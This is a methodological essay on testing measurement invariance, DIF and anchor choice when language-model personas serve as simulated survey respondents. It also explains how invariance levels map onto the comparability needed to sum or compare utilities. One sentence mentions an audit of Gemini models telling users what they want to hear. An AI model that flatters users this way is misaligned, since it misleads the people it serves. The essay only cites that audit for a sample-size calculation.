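Item response theory offers a second test, which doesn't need a separate matching score because one model estimates θ and the item parameters together. *Scale length does matter* sets out the steps. The researcher fits a compact model, in which every item has the same parameters in both groups. She then fits an augmented model that frees the parameters of one item, and computes

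G² = −2 ln L_compact + 2 ln L_augmented,

where L is the maximized likelihood. An item with five categories has one discrimination and four thresholds, so freeing it adds five parameters. Without DIF, G² would exceed 11.07 only one time in twenty. If the log-likelihood rises from −5,204.0 to −5,196.5, G² is 15.0, and she flags the item. She then restores the equality constraints on that item and frees the next one.

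Both models should leave the second group's mean free, as at the scalar step of factor analysis. The *Guide to IRT Invariance Tests in R* (2020) also frees the variance of θ.

### How large is the difference?

Like the chi-square difference test, both procedures will flag trivial differences if the researcher generates enough simulated citizens. In the anxiety data, the uniform effect of age on "I felt fearful" had a chi-square of about 0.64. If the same difference appeared among 15,320 respondents, twenty times as many, the chi-square would be about 12.9 and p would fall from .42 to .0003.

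Researchers therefore also report an effect size, commonly the change in pseudo-R², which measures how much the group terms improve the regression's predictions and doesn't grow with sample size. Cut-offs vary widely. Choi and colleagues report that Zumbo proposed in 1999 to treat changes below .13 as negligible, and that later studies found this limit too lenient. A study in the *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS® Health Organization Conference* gives .02 as the usual limit in PROMIS, a US programme for patient questionnaires.

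Even .02 may be too lenient for someone who wants to add up the answers. All five flagged anxiety items had changes below .01, which Choi and colleagues regard as negligible. But for one of them, "I was easily startled", both thresholds were 0.62 lower in the older group. By the published estimates, two equally anxious people (θ = 1) would have expected answers of about 1.29 (older) and 0.96 (younger) on a scale from 0 to 2, a gap of a third of a point. The log odds differ by 1.06 at the lower threshold and 0.76 at the upper one. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* reproduces a classification from educational testing that counts 0.64 as moderate to large if the estimate is precise enough, so the difference on this item might count as large.

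Choi and colleagues also propose deriving the cut-off from simulation. The software generates, say, 1,000 data sets without DIF, each the same size as the real one, and finds the effect size that chance exceeds only 1% of the time. This works for samples of a few hundred people, but it doesn't solve the problem for simulated citizens. In a larger sample, chance produces smaller changes in pseudo-R², so the cut-off shrinks towards zero and the procedure becomes a significance test again.

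For a target utility, the error in the sum is a better measure. Wallin and Huang define it as the difference between two groups' expected totals at the same θ, which is the sum of the item differences. DIF in opposite directions can cancel out. In the anxiety data, the thresholds of "I worried about other people's reactions to me" were higher in the older group, which partly offset the items with lower ones. Correcting for all five items changed the gap between the age groups only from 0.54 to 0.56 standard deviations. Small differences in the same direction add up. If ten items each shift Republicans' expected answers by 0.1 points, no single item's shift looks serious, but the total is off by one point.

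### Anchors and purification

Each item's test relies on the other items. The likelihood-ratio test holds their parameters equal across the two groups, which puts the groups on a common scale. Psychometricians call items used this way anchors. The matching score has the same role in the regression. If the anchors themselves have DIF, the scale is wrong.

Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items of equal discrimination. On the correct scale, the second group's log odds differ from the first group's by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 at equal θ, so only the last two items have DIF. A researcher who mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor sets its difference to 0. The second group's estimated mean θ then rises by 0.8 to compensate, and the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three sound items now appear to have more DIF than the two faulty ones. Both versions predict the same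 answers, so the data can't show which is correct.

Purification is an attempt to find good anchors step by step:

1. Test every item, using all the items for the matching score.
2. Remove the flagged items from the score.
3. Test every item again with the new score, including those removed.
4. Repeat until the same items are flagged twice in a row.

When researchers test an item, they usually include it in the score, even if they have removed it from the score used to test the other items. Choi and colleagues cite a proof that leaving it out produces too many false alarms. Their software also keeps flagged items but gives them separate parameters in each group, so they still help to estimate θ. This matters for a short questionnaire, because removing two of five questions about a carbon tax would leave little to match on.

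Purification can select the wrong anchor items because the first score includes the faulty ones. If the faulty items are numerous and biased in the same direction, the procedure may remove the sound ones. Wallin and Huang write that convergence alone does not establish that the resulting anchors are invariant.

### Why DIF is always relative to the other items

*A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) shows that the choice of procedure cannot by itself settle which item is faulty. In its hypothetical example, primary and secondary school pupils take three arithmetic problems. The difference in difficulty between problems 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of problem 1 relative to them is not. One analyst uses problems 2 and 3 as anchors, reasoning that faulty items are usually a minority. Another uses problem 1, because curriculum experts consider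 it the only one that both groups should find easy. The two analyses fit the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils pass a given standard in the first and only about 10% do in the second.

The same could happen with the three carbon-tax questions from the previous section. If the first question has moved relative to the other two, the data can't show whether the first is faulty or the other two are. The answer could even determine which party appears to want the tax more.

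In real data, the choice of anchor can change most of the results. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) tested an exam's questions with the first as the anchor, and nearly all the others appeared to differ between the groups. An automatic rule for choosing an anchor selected the twelfth question instead.

Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, test pairs of items because the data determine only the items' relative difficulty. A pair test can show that the relative difficulty of two items differs between groups, but not which item is responsible. To identify the faulty item, the researcher needs an assumption that doesn't come from the answers, such as the common one that most items are sound. Wallin and Huang show that choosing the scale with the smallest total of absolute differences recovers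 the correct scale in their five-item example, because the median difference is 0. If the differences had been 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the same rule would have taken 0.5 as its zero point and wrongly flagged the two sound items.

That assumption is weaker for simulated citizens than for people taking an exam. In an exam, the problems are usually in individual questions, such as an unfamiliar word or a bad translation. A persona prompt comes before every question, so if it changes how the language model uses the scale, it may well change the answers to all of them. If it raises Republicans' log odds by 0.8 on all five items, the differences between items stay the same and neither procedure flags anything. The whole shift then appears in the results as Republicans wanting the tax more. Detecting it would require something outside the questionnaire, such as reference questions on which the researcher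 already knows how the groups compare.

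## What are the items, respondents and groups when the respondents are prompts?

In the carbon-tax examples so far, the groups were simulated Democrats and Republicans, the respondents were individual citizens, and the items were questions about the tax. Surveys of people are usually arranged this way, but ratings from personas can be arranged in others. Each rating belongs to a persona, an outcome and a question, so 40 personas answering four questions about each of 60 outcomes produce a block of 40 × 60 × 4 = 9,600 numbers. Factor analysis uses a separate table for each group, with observations in the rows and items in the columns. The researcher has to decide which dimensions of the block become groups, rows and columns, and her choice determines what a failed test means.

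| Design | Group | Observation | Item | Latent variable | Meaning of unequal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Personas as groups | One persona | One outcome | One intensity question | How strongly the persona wants each outcome | The persona answers one question higher or lower than its other answers predict |
| 2. Classes as groups | A demographic class, such as Democrats | One simulated citizen | One intensity question about a single outcome | How strongly each citizen wants that outcome | The class answers one question higher or lower than its other answers predict |
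| 3. Outcomes as items | A demographic class | One simulated citizen | One outcome, rated once | Whatever the outcomes have in common, such as support for public spending | The class wants one outcome more or less than its other ratings predict, or uses the scale differently for it |

If each persona is a group, the nurse from Ohio has her own table of 60 rows and four columns, and so does the student from Oregon. The latent intensity varies between outcomes, since the nurse badly wants a carbon tax but hardly cares about a kayak. This design comes closest to what a target utility requires, because the utility is a sum over individual personas. It is rarely practical with people, because few would answer 240 questions.

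With classes as groups, the researcher analyses one outcome at a time, so 60 outcomes require 60 analyses. Each analysis estimates one set of loadings per class and assumes they apply to everyone in it. If half of the simulated Democrats add two points to every answer, the model estimates that they want the outcome more. Equal loadings for Democrats and Republicans therefore don't show that two particular Democrats use the scale alike.

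### When a real preference looks like a faulty scale

Suppose rural and urban personas rate four outcomes once each: more money for schools, buses, parental leave and farm subsidies. Both groups average 6 on the first three. The rural personas average 8 on farm subsidies, and the urban personas average 5. If the researcher uses the outcomes as items, the latent variable is something like general support for public spending, and the two groups appear to have the same level of it. The test then flags farm subsidies, because rural personas rate them three points higher than equally supportive urban personas do.

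The obvious explanation is that the rural personas want farm subsidies more, a preference the ratings were meant to record. If so, the researcher removes that preference from the target utility when she drops the flagged item or corrects its intercept. With only one rating per outcome, she can't tell whether the three points reflect a preference or a different use of the scale.

Several intensity questions about farm subsidies would help. If rural personas want the subsidies more, they should score higher on all the questions, in proportion to the loadings. If they score higher only on the question about disappointment, the difference comes from something about that question. An answering habit that raised all the scores in proportion to the loadings would still look like a stronger preference, as in the previous section.

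People often have preferences for particular things. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed 49 survey items that about 2,000 participants answered twice, typically four weeks apart. It split each answer into the item's average answer and the person's deviation from it. Of the variance in these deviations, 6.4% came from some people answering generally higher or lower than others, 54.8% from stable differences on particular items, and 38.8% from noise. A model with outcomes as items counts such item-specific differences as residual variance when they vary within a class, and as unequal intercepts when their averages differ between classes.

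Simulated citizens have fewer of these differences. The language-model predictions that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered only about a tenth of the stable item-specific part. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found that personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in personas' answers as in people's. A factor model with outcomes as items might therefore fit personas well because their answers follow party so closely. That fit would be a sign of caricature, and the researcher would learn little about the scale from it.

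### Why each outcome needs at least three questions

A factor test of one latent intensity has to estimate the loadings from the covariances between questions. A single question gives no covariances, and two questions give only one, which can't determine two loadings.

In the earlier carbon-tax example, with the variance of η at 1, the Democrats' loadings of 2, 1.5 and 1 gave covariances of 3 (questions 1 and 2), 2 (1 and 3) and 1.5 (2 and 3). With only the first two questions, the researcher would have just the 3, which fits loadings of 2 and 1.5 as well as loadings of 1 and 3. The third question settles the matter:

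λ₁²·ψ = (3 × 2) / 1.5 = 4

so the first loading is 2 if the variance of η is 1. Three questions are therefore the minimum for estimating the loadings, and testing the model's fit takes a fourth. In its analysis of questionnaire-based profiles, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) avoids short questionnaires with at most two or three items per trait, because they give unreliable estimates of the variance within a trait. Whether a language model has anything that deserves to be called a latent intensity is a separate question, which a later section takes up.

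### Where the variance comes from

Personas' answers vary partly because their profiles differ, which is the variation a researcher wants. They also vary because the model samples its answers at random and because the wording of a question affects the answer.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the nurse's prompt has a 90% chance of producing an 8 and a 10% chance of producing a 7. The variance of her answer is then 0.09. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the variance rises to 0.19. At 0.5, they become 98.8% and 1.2%, and the variance falls to 0.01. At 0, the model always answers 8. The variance of her answer is part of the residual variance, which strict invariance requires to be equal across groups, so the result of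 that test can depend on the temperature.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied the effect of wording. They had simulated shoppers read a customer's wish to buy sneakers, phrased in 50 ways, and say whether they would be interested in the product too. In their model, the log odds of a "yes" from persona i to phrasing j are

log odds = (the persona's own level) + u_j + ε_ij

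where u_j shifts every persona in the same direction and ε_ij shifts only one. Across nine models from the Mistral and Qwen families, they estimated that between 9% and 48% of the variance due to wording was shared by all personas.

If every persona gets the same wording, the effect that wording has on all of them does little harm to an invariance test, because it moves a question's intercept equally for everyone. An effect specific to one persona is more troublesome. If a phrasing raises the nurse's answers but not the student's, their intercepts differ and scalar invariance fails, although another phrasing might have removed or reversed the difference. A researcher who uses only one phrasing can't distinguish this from a lasting difference in how the two personas use the scale.

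The shared part matters when someone averages or sums over personas, because adding personas doesn't cancel it out. By Helm and Priebe's estimates for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the random shift in average log odds from a single phrasing has a standard deviation of 1.07 with 50 personas and 1.06 with 5,000.

Standard tests don't account for this dependence. Helm and Priebe split the sneaker phrasings into two halves and compared them as if they described different products. With 50 personas, the sign test, which treats personas as independent, detected a preference in roughly 50% to 70% of samples for most models, when it should have detected one in 5%. Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that swaps the product labels of whole phrasings, and its error rate stayed close to 5%.

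They also advise using a fixed number of queries for more phrasings rather than more repeats. With the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, asking 20 phrasings five times each detected a difference between sneakers and boots in every sample, while asking five phrasings 20 times each detected it in 49% of samples. These were yes-or-no answers, so the effects on ratings may be larger or smaller.

### Repeated draws are not new citizens

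If a researcher asks the nurse persona the same question 20 times, all 20 answers come from one simulated respondent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating these answers as independent participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The error is easiest to see at a temperature of 0, where the repeats are identical. Suppose a researcher has 50 personas and copies each one 20 times to get 1,000 rows. The means and covariances barely change, so the misfit stays the same, but χ² grows with the number of rows and becomes about 20 times as large. A correct model with two degrees of freedom has an average χ² of 2. Copying the rows would raise that to about 41, far above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The RMSEA would be 0.14, which most researchers would call poor, so the fit statistics would lead the researcher to reject a correct model.

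At higher temperatures, the repeats differ but remain correlated. The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ICC

where m is the number of answers per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, applies it to 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The ICC was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones. Repeated answers from one persona may be much more alike. With 20 answers each from 50 personas and an ICC of 0.8, the design effect would be 16.2, and the 1,000 answers would be worth about 62.

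*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample sizes on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the raw count. The units are the personas when the groups are classes, and the outcomes when the groups are personas. In the second case, 20 variants of the same climate policy would count for much less than 20 different outcomes.

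Using personas as groups creates another dependence. The multi-group model assumes independent samples, but all the personas rate the same outcomes. If one outcome gets unusually high answers to the disappointment question because of its text, the estimates for both the nurse and the student are affected. Much of this shared error cancels when the researcher compares the two, so the standard test is probably too cautious here. She can get better standard errors with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 60 outcomes with replacement, keeping every persona's answers to each, and re-estimating the model.

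### How reliable are a persona's answers?

A researcher who finds her personas too uniform may be tempted to add variety by raising the temperature. Bang and colleagues examined this remedy and two others, telling the model to avoid stereotypes and giving each persona a backstory. They measured test-retest reliability, the correlation between two independent answers from the same persona, as

reliability = (variance between personas) / (variance between personas + variance within a persona)

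If the personas' average answers have a variance of 1, and each persona's answers vary around its average with a variance of 1, the reliability is 0.5.

The comparison group was people who answered 14 policy questions twice, ten days apart. On Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, personas with the common remedies reached only 33% to 59% of the human reliability. Their answers crossed the scale's midpoint 14.9% to 18.1% of the time, compared with 8.1% for people. Plain demographic personas reached 52% of the human reliability, so most of the remedies lowered reliability that was already poor.

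Bang and colleagues propose making the personas differ in lasting ways instead. Each persona gets a level of political engagement, a set of values and, unless it is among the most engaged, explicit disagreements with its party's positions. They also sharpen the answer probabilities, much as a lower temperature would. On Qwen, these personas reached 95% of human reliability.

The shortfall depends on the model. On Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the comparison methods reached 61% to 98% of human reliability, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was at least as reliable as people with every type of persona. But some of the apparent stability depends on repeating the same words. When Bang and colleagues reworded the questions for the second round, the comparison methods fell to 32–44% on Qwen and 37–89% on Gemma, while the new personas reached 83% and 101%, respectively.

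Random answers also make an invariance test easier to pass. They increase the residual variance, which makes the loadings less precise and real differences between groups harder to detect. The extra variety from a higher temperature could therefore hide a difference in scale use.

Averaging several answers reduces the noise. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared the answers that 50 models, without personas, gave to repeated items. For three items repeated with identical prompts, 70.5% of the answers matched exactly, but the correlation between the first and second answers was only .55. When the study averaged each model's answers over 35 repeated items, the correlation was .915.

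### One context or many?

The researcher can ask a persona all the questions in one prompt or ask each in a separate prompt. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) lists this among the many choices that can change a simulated sample, often substantially and in ways that nobody understands well.

When several questions share a context, the model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones. If it has answered 8 to "how strongly do you want this?", it may repeat the 8 for "how disappointed would you be?". The answers then correlate for a reason other than η, which violates the standard factor model's assumption that residuals are uncorrelated.

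Suppose this copying adds 1 to each of the three covariances in the earlier example, making them 4, 3 and 2.5. A one-factor model still fits perfectly, but its loadings are now about 2.19, 1.83 and 1.37 instead of 2, 1.5 and 1. The ratios between the loadings have changed, so if the language model copies more for Republicans than for Democrats, metric invariance appears to fail. If the language model copies only between neighbouring questions, a one-factor model with four questions may fit badly.

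A shared context can also make a detail assumed in a single run look like a lasting preference. In one run, the model may assume something the profile leaves open, such as the nurse having asthma, and give high answers to every question about clean air. In the next run it may not. Answers from the same run correlate strongly, so the factor model fits well, but the supposed intensity changes from run to run.

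Asking each question in a separate prompt prevents the model from copying earlier answers or carrying invented details between questions. The random part of each answer is then independent, and the remaining residual correlations come from the prompts, for example when two questions have similar wording. But the persona may be less coherent. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) found that additional context made personas more consistent. The study compared different tasks, such as surveys, essays and conversations, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of asking survey questions together.

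Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, come closer to a direct comparison. They had models play Lithuanian employees and answer 68 questions about work. For 30 profiles and five models, they compared asking everything in one call with making a separate call for each questionnaire or for each of the 12 subscales. Splitting by questionnaire moved subscale scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. With 12 calls, the shift reached 1.26 for one model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that splitting weakens the persona's consistency, but a shift in scores doesn't show which version represents the persona better. They also suspect that models keep reusing a number they chose early in a call. They couldn't test whether splitting reduces this reuse, because they examined the factor structure only for answers given in a single call.

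When they repeated the survey 20 times for 30 profiles, the median reliability across models was .87, above the published human figure of .78. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most reliable model in Bang and colleagues' study, also answered all of a persona's questions in one call. A shared context may therefore improve reliability, but neither study measured the same model's reliability with and without one.

Separate prompts are the better default for a factor test because they remove an obvious source of correlated residuals. But if the final system will collect all its ratings in one context, the researcher has to test ratings collected that way, because passing the test with separate prompts wouldn't show that single-context ratings are comparable.

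### An illustrative protocol

The following plan is an example for 40 personas, 60 outcomes and four questions. Its numbers don't come from a power analysis. It treats each persona as a group and assumes that the final system will ask each question separately.

1. **Personas.** The researcher writes 40 profiles from 40 different census records. Repeated answers from a profile never count as another persona.
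2. **Outcomes.** She removes near-duplicates from the list that the target utility will cover and draws 60 outcomes at random.
3. **Questions.** She asks how strongly the persona wants or opposes the outcome, how pleased or upset it would be if the outcome happened, how it would feel if the outcome became impossible, and how much it would give up to bring it about or prevent it. All answers run from 0 to 10, with 5 for indifference, and she reverses the third scale so that high numbers always mean wanting the outcome. Without a neutral midpoint, a persona might answer 0 to every question about anything it opposes, and a straight line would describe those answers badly.
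4. **Main data.** She writes five phrasings of each question and puts each to every persona in a fresh prompt, at a temperature of 1. This gives 5 × 9,600 = 48,000 ratings.
5. **Checks.** She asks the first phrasing again, for another 9,600 ratings, to measure reliability. She also asks the four questions about each outcome together in one prompt, which takes 2,400 calls. If the questions covary more strongly there than in separate prompts, the shared context is adding correlation.
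6. **Analysis.** She averages the five phrasings in the main data, which leaves 40 tables of 60 rows and four columns, and fits the four invariance models. With free latent means at the scalar step, the configural, metric, scalar and strict models have 80, 197, 314 and 470 degrees of freedom. She then bootstraps the outcomes to get standard errors for the differences between personas.

Averaging over phrasings makes sense only if the target utility will be calculated from the same averages, because strict invariance of an average of five answers doesn't guarantee strict invariance of a single answer.

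Before collecting any data, the researcher should write down the model version, the temperature, every prompt and the rule for refusals and invalid answers. She should also choose the estimator, the cut-offs and the largest error she would tolerate in the summed ratings. Otherwise, because new data are so easy to collect, she could keep changing the prompt until the test passed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, for example, settled their analysis plan before making any model calls.

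She should also choose in advance which pairs of personas to compare. Forty personas form 780 pairs, and if she tested each at the 5% level, about 39 would appear to differ by chance. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends a small number of planned comparisons with a correction for multiple testing, such as Holm's procedure.

With sixty outcomes, the test can detect only fairly large differences between two personas. Suppose a question has a loading of 2, and the residual variance and the variance of η are both 1. Even if the researcher knew η exactly and the two personas' errors were independent, the personas' loadings would have to differ by about 0.36, or 18%, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Estimating η makes the test less precise. The software may also fail to find a solution, as happened to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė when they fitted three-factor models to samples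 of 100. The researcher should therefore first run the whole analysis on artificial ratings with known differences between personas, and increase the number of outcomes if the analysis misses differences large enough to change the sum.

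## Which comparisons of utility does each level of invariance permit?

A researcher who has run the four invariance tests knows which features of her personas' scales she can treat as equal. Whether she can combine the ratings into a target utility also depends on the rule she uses. Picking the policy with the highest total requires comparing how far apart each citizen's ratings are, while picking the policy that is best for its least satisfied citizen requires comparing how high the ratings are. Economists worked out in the 1970s how much comparability each kind of rule requires, and their classes of comparability correspond closely to the psychometric levels.

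### The informational classes

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes. Some, like Alfred Marshall, treated people's welfare as fully comparable, and others, like Lionel Robbins, as not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements require only partial comparability. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described a general way to state such assumptions, which rules out a kind of information by requiring the social ranking to stay the same when only that information changes.

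The classes in the table follow *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977). u_i is citizen i's utility from a policy, c is any constant and s is any positive number. A subscript i means that the value can differ between citizens.

| Class | Changes to the utilities that must leave the social ranking the same | What one can compare between citizens |
|---|---|---|
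| Ordinal, non-comparable | Any increasing function, a different one for each citizen | Nothing |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | c_i + s_i·u_i | Nothing |
| Unit comparability | c_i + s·u_i | Gains and losses |
| Level comparability | Any increasing function, the same one for every citizen | Levels |
| Full comparability | c + s·u_i | Gains, losses and levels |

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that a comparison is meaningful in a class only if every permitted change preserves it. "The nurse wants the carbon tax more than the student does" compares levels. It is meaningless under unit comparability, because adding a constant to the student's utilities can reverse it. "The nurse would gain more from the tax than the student would lose" remains meaningful, because the constants cancel and s multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

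Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, if utilities cannot be compared between people, no acceptable rule can rank three or more policies consistently, follow unanimous preferences, and rank any two policies using only what people think of those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorial, meaning that one person's strict preferences always become society's (Bossert and Weymark, 2004, *Utility in Social Choice*). Majority voting is not dictatorial, but it can rank policies inconsistently, since majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

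Knowing the intensity of each citizen's preferences doesn't help if intensities can't be compared between citizens, as Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose a citizen's utilities from two policies are 4 and 5. An increasing function can turn them into 1 and 9, but so can the straight line 8u − 31. With only two policies, straight lines can produce any result that increasing functions can, so the cardinal class permits no more rules than the ordinal one. Asking personas for ratings instead of rankings therefore adds nothing unless at least the units are comparable between personas.

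One way around this is to let other policies influence the ranking of X and Y. For example, a researcher could standardize each persona's ratings over all 60 outcomes and add up the results. But then adding a sixty-first outcome could change whether X or Y ranks higher. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) acknowledge that a voting procedure can produce comparisons of utility in this way, but doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging what is good for society.

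### Three citizens and two policies

Suppose citizens A, B and C rate policies X and Y from 0 to 10. A gives them 8 and 6, B gives 4 and 5, and C gives 6 and 5.5. The utilitarian rule picks the policy with the highest sum of ratings, while the maximin rule picks the policy whose lowest rating is highest. The table shows which policy each rule picks when B's ratings change.

| B's ratings of X and Y | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Lowest for X | Lowest for Y |
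|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5, as given | 18 | 16.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 and 8, after adding 3 | 21 | 19.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 12 and 15, after tripling | 26 | 26.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

With the ratings as given, X wins on the sum and Y wins under maximin. But B's persona prompt may make the model answer three points lower than it would for A or C when the preference is equally strong. The second row corrects for this. X still wins on the sum by 1.5 points, and it now also wins under maximin because B is no longer the least satisfied citizen.

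Alternatively, the prompt may mute B's answers, so that a change in desire that moves A's or C's ratings by three points moves B's by only one. Tripling B's ratings corrects for this, and Y's total then comes out ahead by half a point. Some corrected ratings exceed 10, which is fine because they are no longer answers on the printed scale.

The added constant has no effect on the sum's winner because it enters both of B's ratings:

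Σ[(c_i + s·u_i(X)) − (c_i + s·u_i(Y))] = s·Σ[u_i(X) − u_i(Y)]

The change multiplies X's lead by a positive number, so the lead keeps its sign. Comparing utilitarian totals therefore requires citizens' utilities to have equal units but not equal origins. If each citizen had a separate scale factor s_i, the factors could not be taken outside the sum, and the lead could change sign.

Approximate knowledge of the units can be enough to choose between X and Y. A and C together gain 2.5 points from X, while B loses one, so Y has the higher total utility only if B's unit is worth more than 2.5 of theirs. A researcher who knew that B's unit was worth at most twice theirs could choose X. Sen's 1970 article develops a continuum of such assumptions between no comparability and full comparability.

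The constants cancel only if the same citizens rate both policies. If B refuses to rate Y, B's habit of answering low lowers X's average but not Y's. The same problem arises if one set of personas rates X and another rates Y. In the simulated citizen assembly, each question had its own six citizens, but each of them compared both outcomes. A version that drew new citizens for each outcome and asked them for ratings would need comparable levels even to compute a utilitarian total.

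The shifted ratings also have to fit on the scale. Suppose A's prompt makes the model answer three points higher. A's rating of Y rises from 6 to 9, but the rating of X can rise only from 8 to 10, the top of the scale. The gap between them shrinks from two points to one, and X's lead in the sum falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Near the ends of the scale, a difference in origin can therefore also change the gaps between ratings, as a difference in units does.

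Threshold rules, like maximin, need comparable utility levels. A rule that rejects any policy a citizen rates below 4.5 would reject X on the original ratings but accept it after the three-point correction. Even full comparability doesn't fix the meaning of 4.5, since it permits adding 3 to everyone's utilities. The researcher would therefore have to tie the threshold to something on the common scale, such as how much a particular citizen wants a reference outcome.

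### Why a common unit leads to the sum

If utilities share a common unit, policies can be ranked by the sum of citizens' utilities. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that this is the only permissible rule that meets three further conditions. The ranking of two policies must depend only on the utilities from those two. A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher. Swapping two citizens' utilities must not change the ranking, a condition called anonymity.

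Their proof compares two policies with equal totals. Suppose the units are comparable, X again has utilities of 8, 4 and 6, and a policy Z has utilities of 7, 5 and 6.

1. Anonymity allows us to put the numbers for each policy in increasing order, which gives 4, 6, 8 for X and 5, 6, 7 for Z.
2. Unit comparability allows us to subtract a constant from a citizen's utilities as long as we subtract it for both policies. Taking away the smaller number at each position leaves 0, 0, 1 for X and 1, 0, 0 for Z.
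3. Sorting again gives 0, 0, 1 for both.

X and Z must therefore rank equally, and repeating the steps shows the same for any two policies with equal totals. When the totals differ, the condition that favours improvements determines the ranking.

Full comparability also permits rules that protect the worst-off. The best known is leximin, which works like maximin but compares the second-lowest utilities if the lowest ones tie. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that, with at least three people, full comparability and a few conditions of fairness and consistency leave only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total utility whenever the totals differ.

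A compromise between the two, which adds up utilities but gives more weight to low ones, requires even more. One family of these rules replaces each utility u with −e^(−γu) before adding, where a larger γ gives more weight to the worse-off. With γ = 0.5 and the original ratings of the three citizens, Y wins with a total of −0.196 against −0.203 for X. If we divide all the ratings by ten, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, X wins with −2.230 against −2.279 for Y. Full comparability treats the two versions as equivalent, so this rule needs a unit whose size has a fixed meaning, which none of the invariance tests can provide.

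A fixed zero would also add information. Nebel (2024) considers an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person has twice another's welfare. Counting opposition to a policy double would require at least a meaningful zero, to separate wanting the policy from opposing it. The illustrative protocol in the previous section labels 5 as indifference, but equal intercepts don't show that personas use 5 to mean indifference. The intercepts would still be equal if every persona's point of indifference were 6.

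### From invariance to comparability

The correspondence follows from the fact that the answers don't fix the origin or the unit of η. Treat each persona as a group g, and let η be how much it wants each policy. Replacing η with η* = c_g + s_g·η leaves the factor model's predictions unchanged if the loadings and intercepts change too:

λ*_ig = λ_ig / s_g

τ*_ig = τ_ig − λ_ig·c_g / s_g

The levels of invariance differ in which of these changes they rule out.

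Configural invariance doesn't require any parameters to be equal across personas, so each persona can have its own c_g and s_g. Transformations with a separate c_g and s_g for each persona define the cardinal, non-comparable class. The researcher can say that the nurse's preference for the tax over the kayak is twice as strong as her preference for the kayak over nothing, but can't compare either preference with any of the student's.

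Metric invariance requires equal loadings. If the loadings start equal, dividing them by s_g keeps them equal only if s_g is the same for every persona. The constants c_g can still differ, because they affect only the intercepts. Metric invariance therefore gives unit comparability. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so c_g must be the same for every persona too, which gives full comparability.

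| Level | Changes to η still allowed | Class | Rules it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | c_g + s_g·η | Cardinal, non-comparable | None that treats citizens equally and follows unanimous preferences |
| Metric | c_g + s·η | Unit comparability | Utilitarian sum |
| Scalar | c + s·η | Full comparability | Utilitarian sum, maximin, leximin |

Strict invariance permits no further comparisons of η, because the residual variances involve neither c_g nor s_g. It does matter for averages of raw answers on short scales, as Tse and colleagues showed.

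If the scale is long enough for the straight-line model to hold, the correspondence also applies to raw ratings. With loadings of 2, 1.5 and 1, as in the carbon-tax example, one more unit of wanting raises the total over the three questions by 4.5 points for every persona. The difference between a persona's totals for X and Y is 4.5 times the difference in wanting, plus noise, whatever the persona's intercepts are. The researcher can add up these raw totals without estimating each persona's η.

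Equal intercepts are no use without equal loadings. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved the economic counterpart, that a common origin without a common unit permits no more rules than having neither. Because the common origin is arbitrary, we can add a constant to everyone's utilities, and because there is no common unit, we can also rescale any one citizen's. Suppose we add 10 to everyone's, double B's, subtract 10 from everyone's and then halve B's. A and C are back where they started, but B's utilities are all five points higher. These permitted changes have moved B's origin relative to the others', so the common origin carried no information.

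Some economists find unit comparability without level comparability an odd assumption. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves thought it less natural than full comparability, and suspected that anyone able to compare gains between people could just as easily compare levels. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, called it somewhat arbitrary and instead derived utilitarianism under full comparability, with additional conditions. For ratings, however, the assumption is easy to motivate, because a persona prompt that makes the model answer a point higher on everything changes the levels but not the gains. Ratings can also pass the metric test and then fail the scalar one, and a researcher who wants only a sum has good reason to keep ratings that do.

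### What the correspondence assumes
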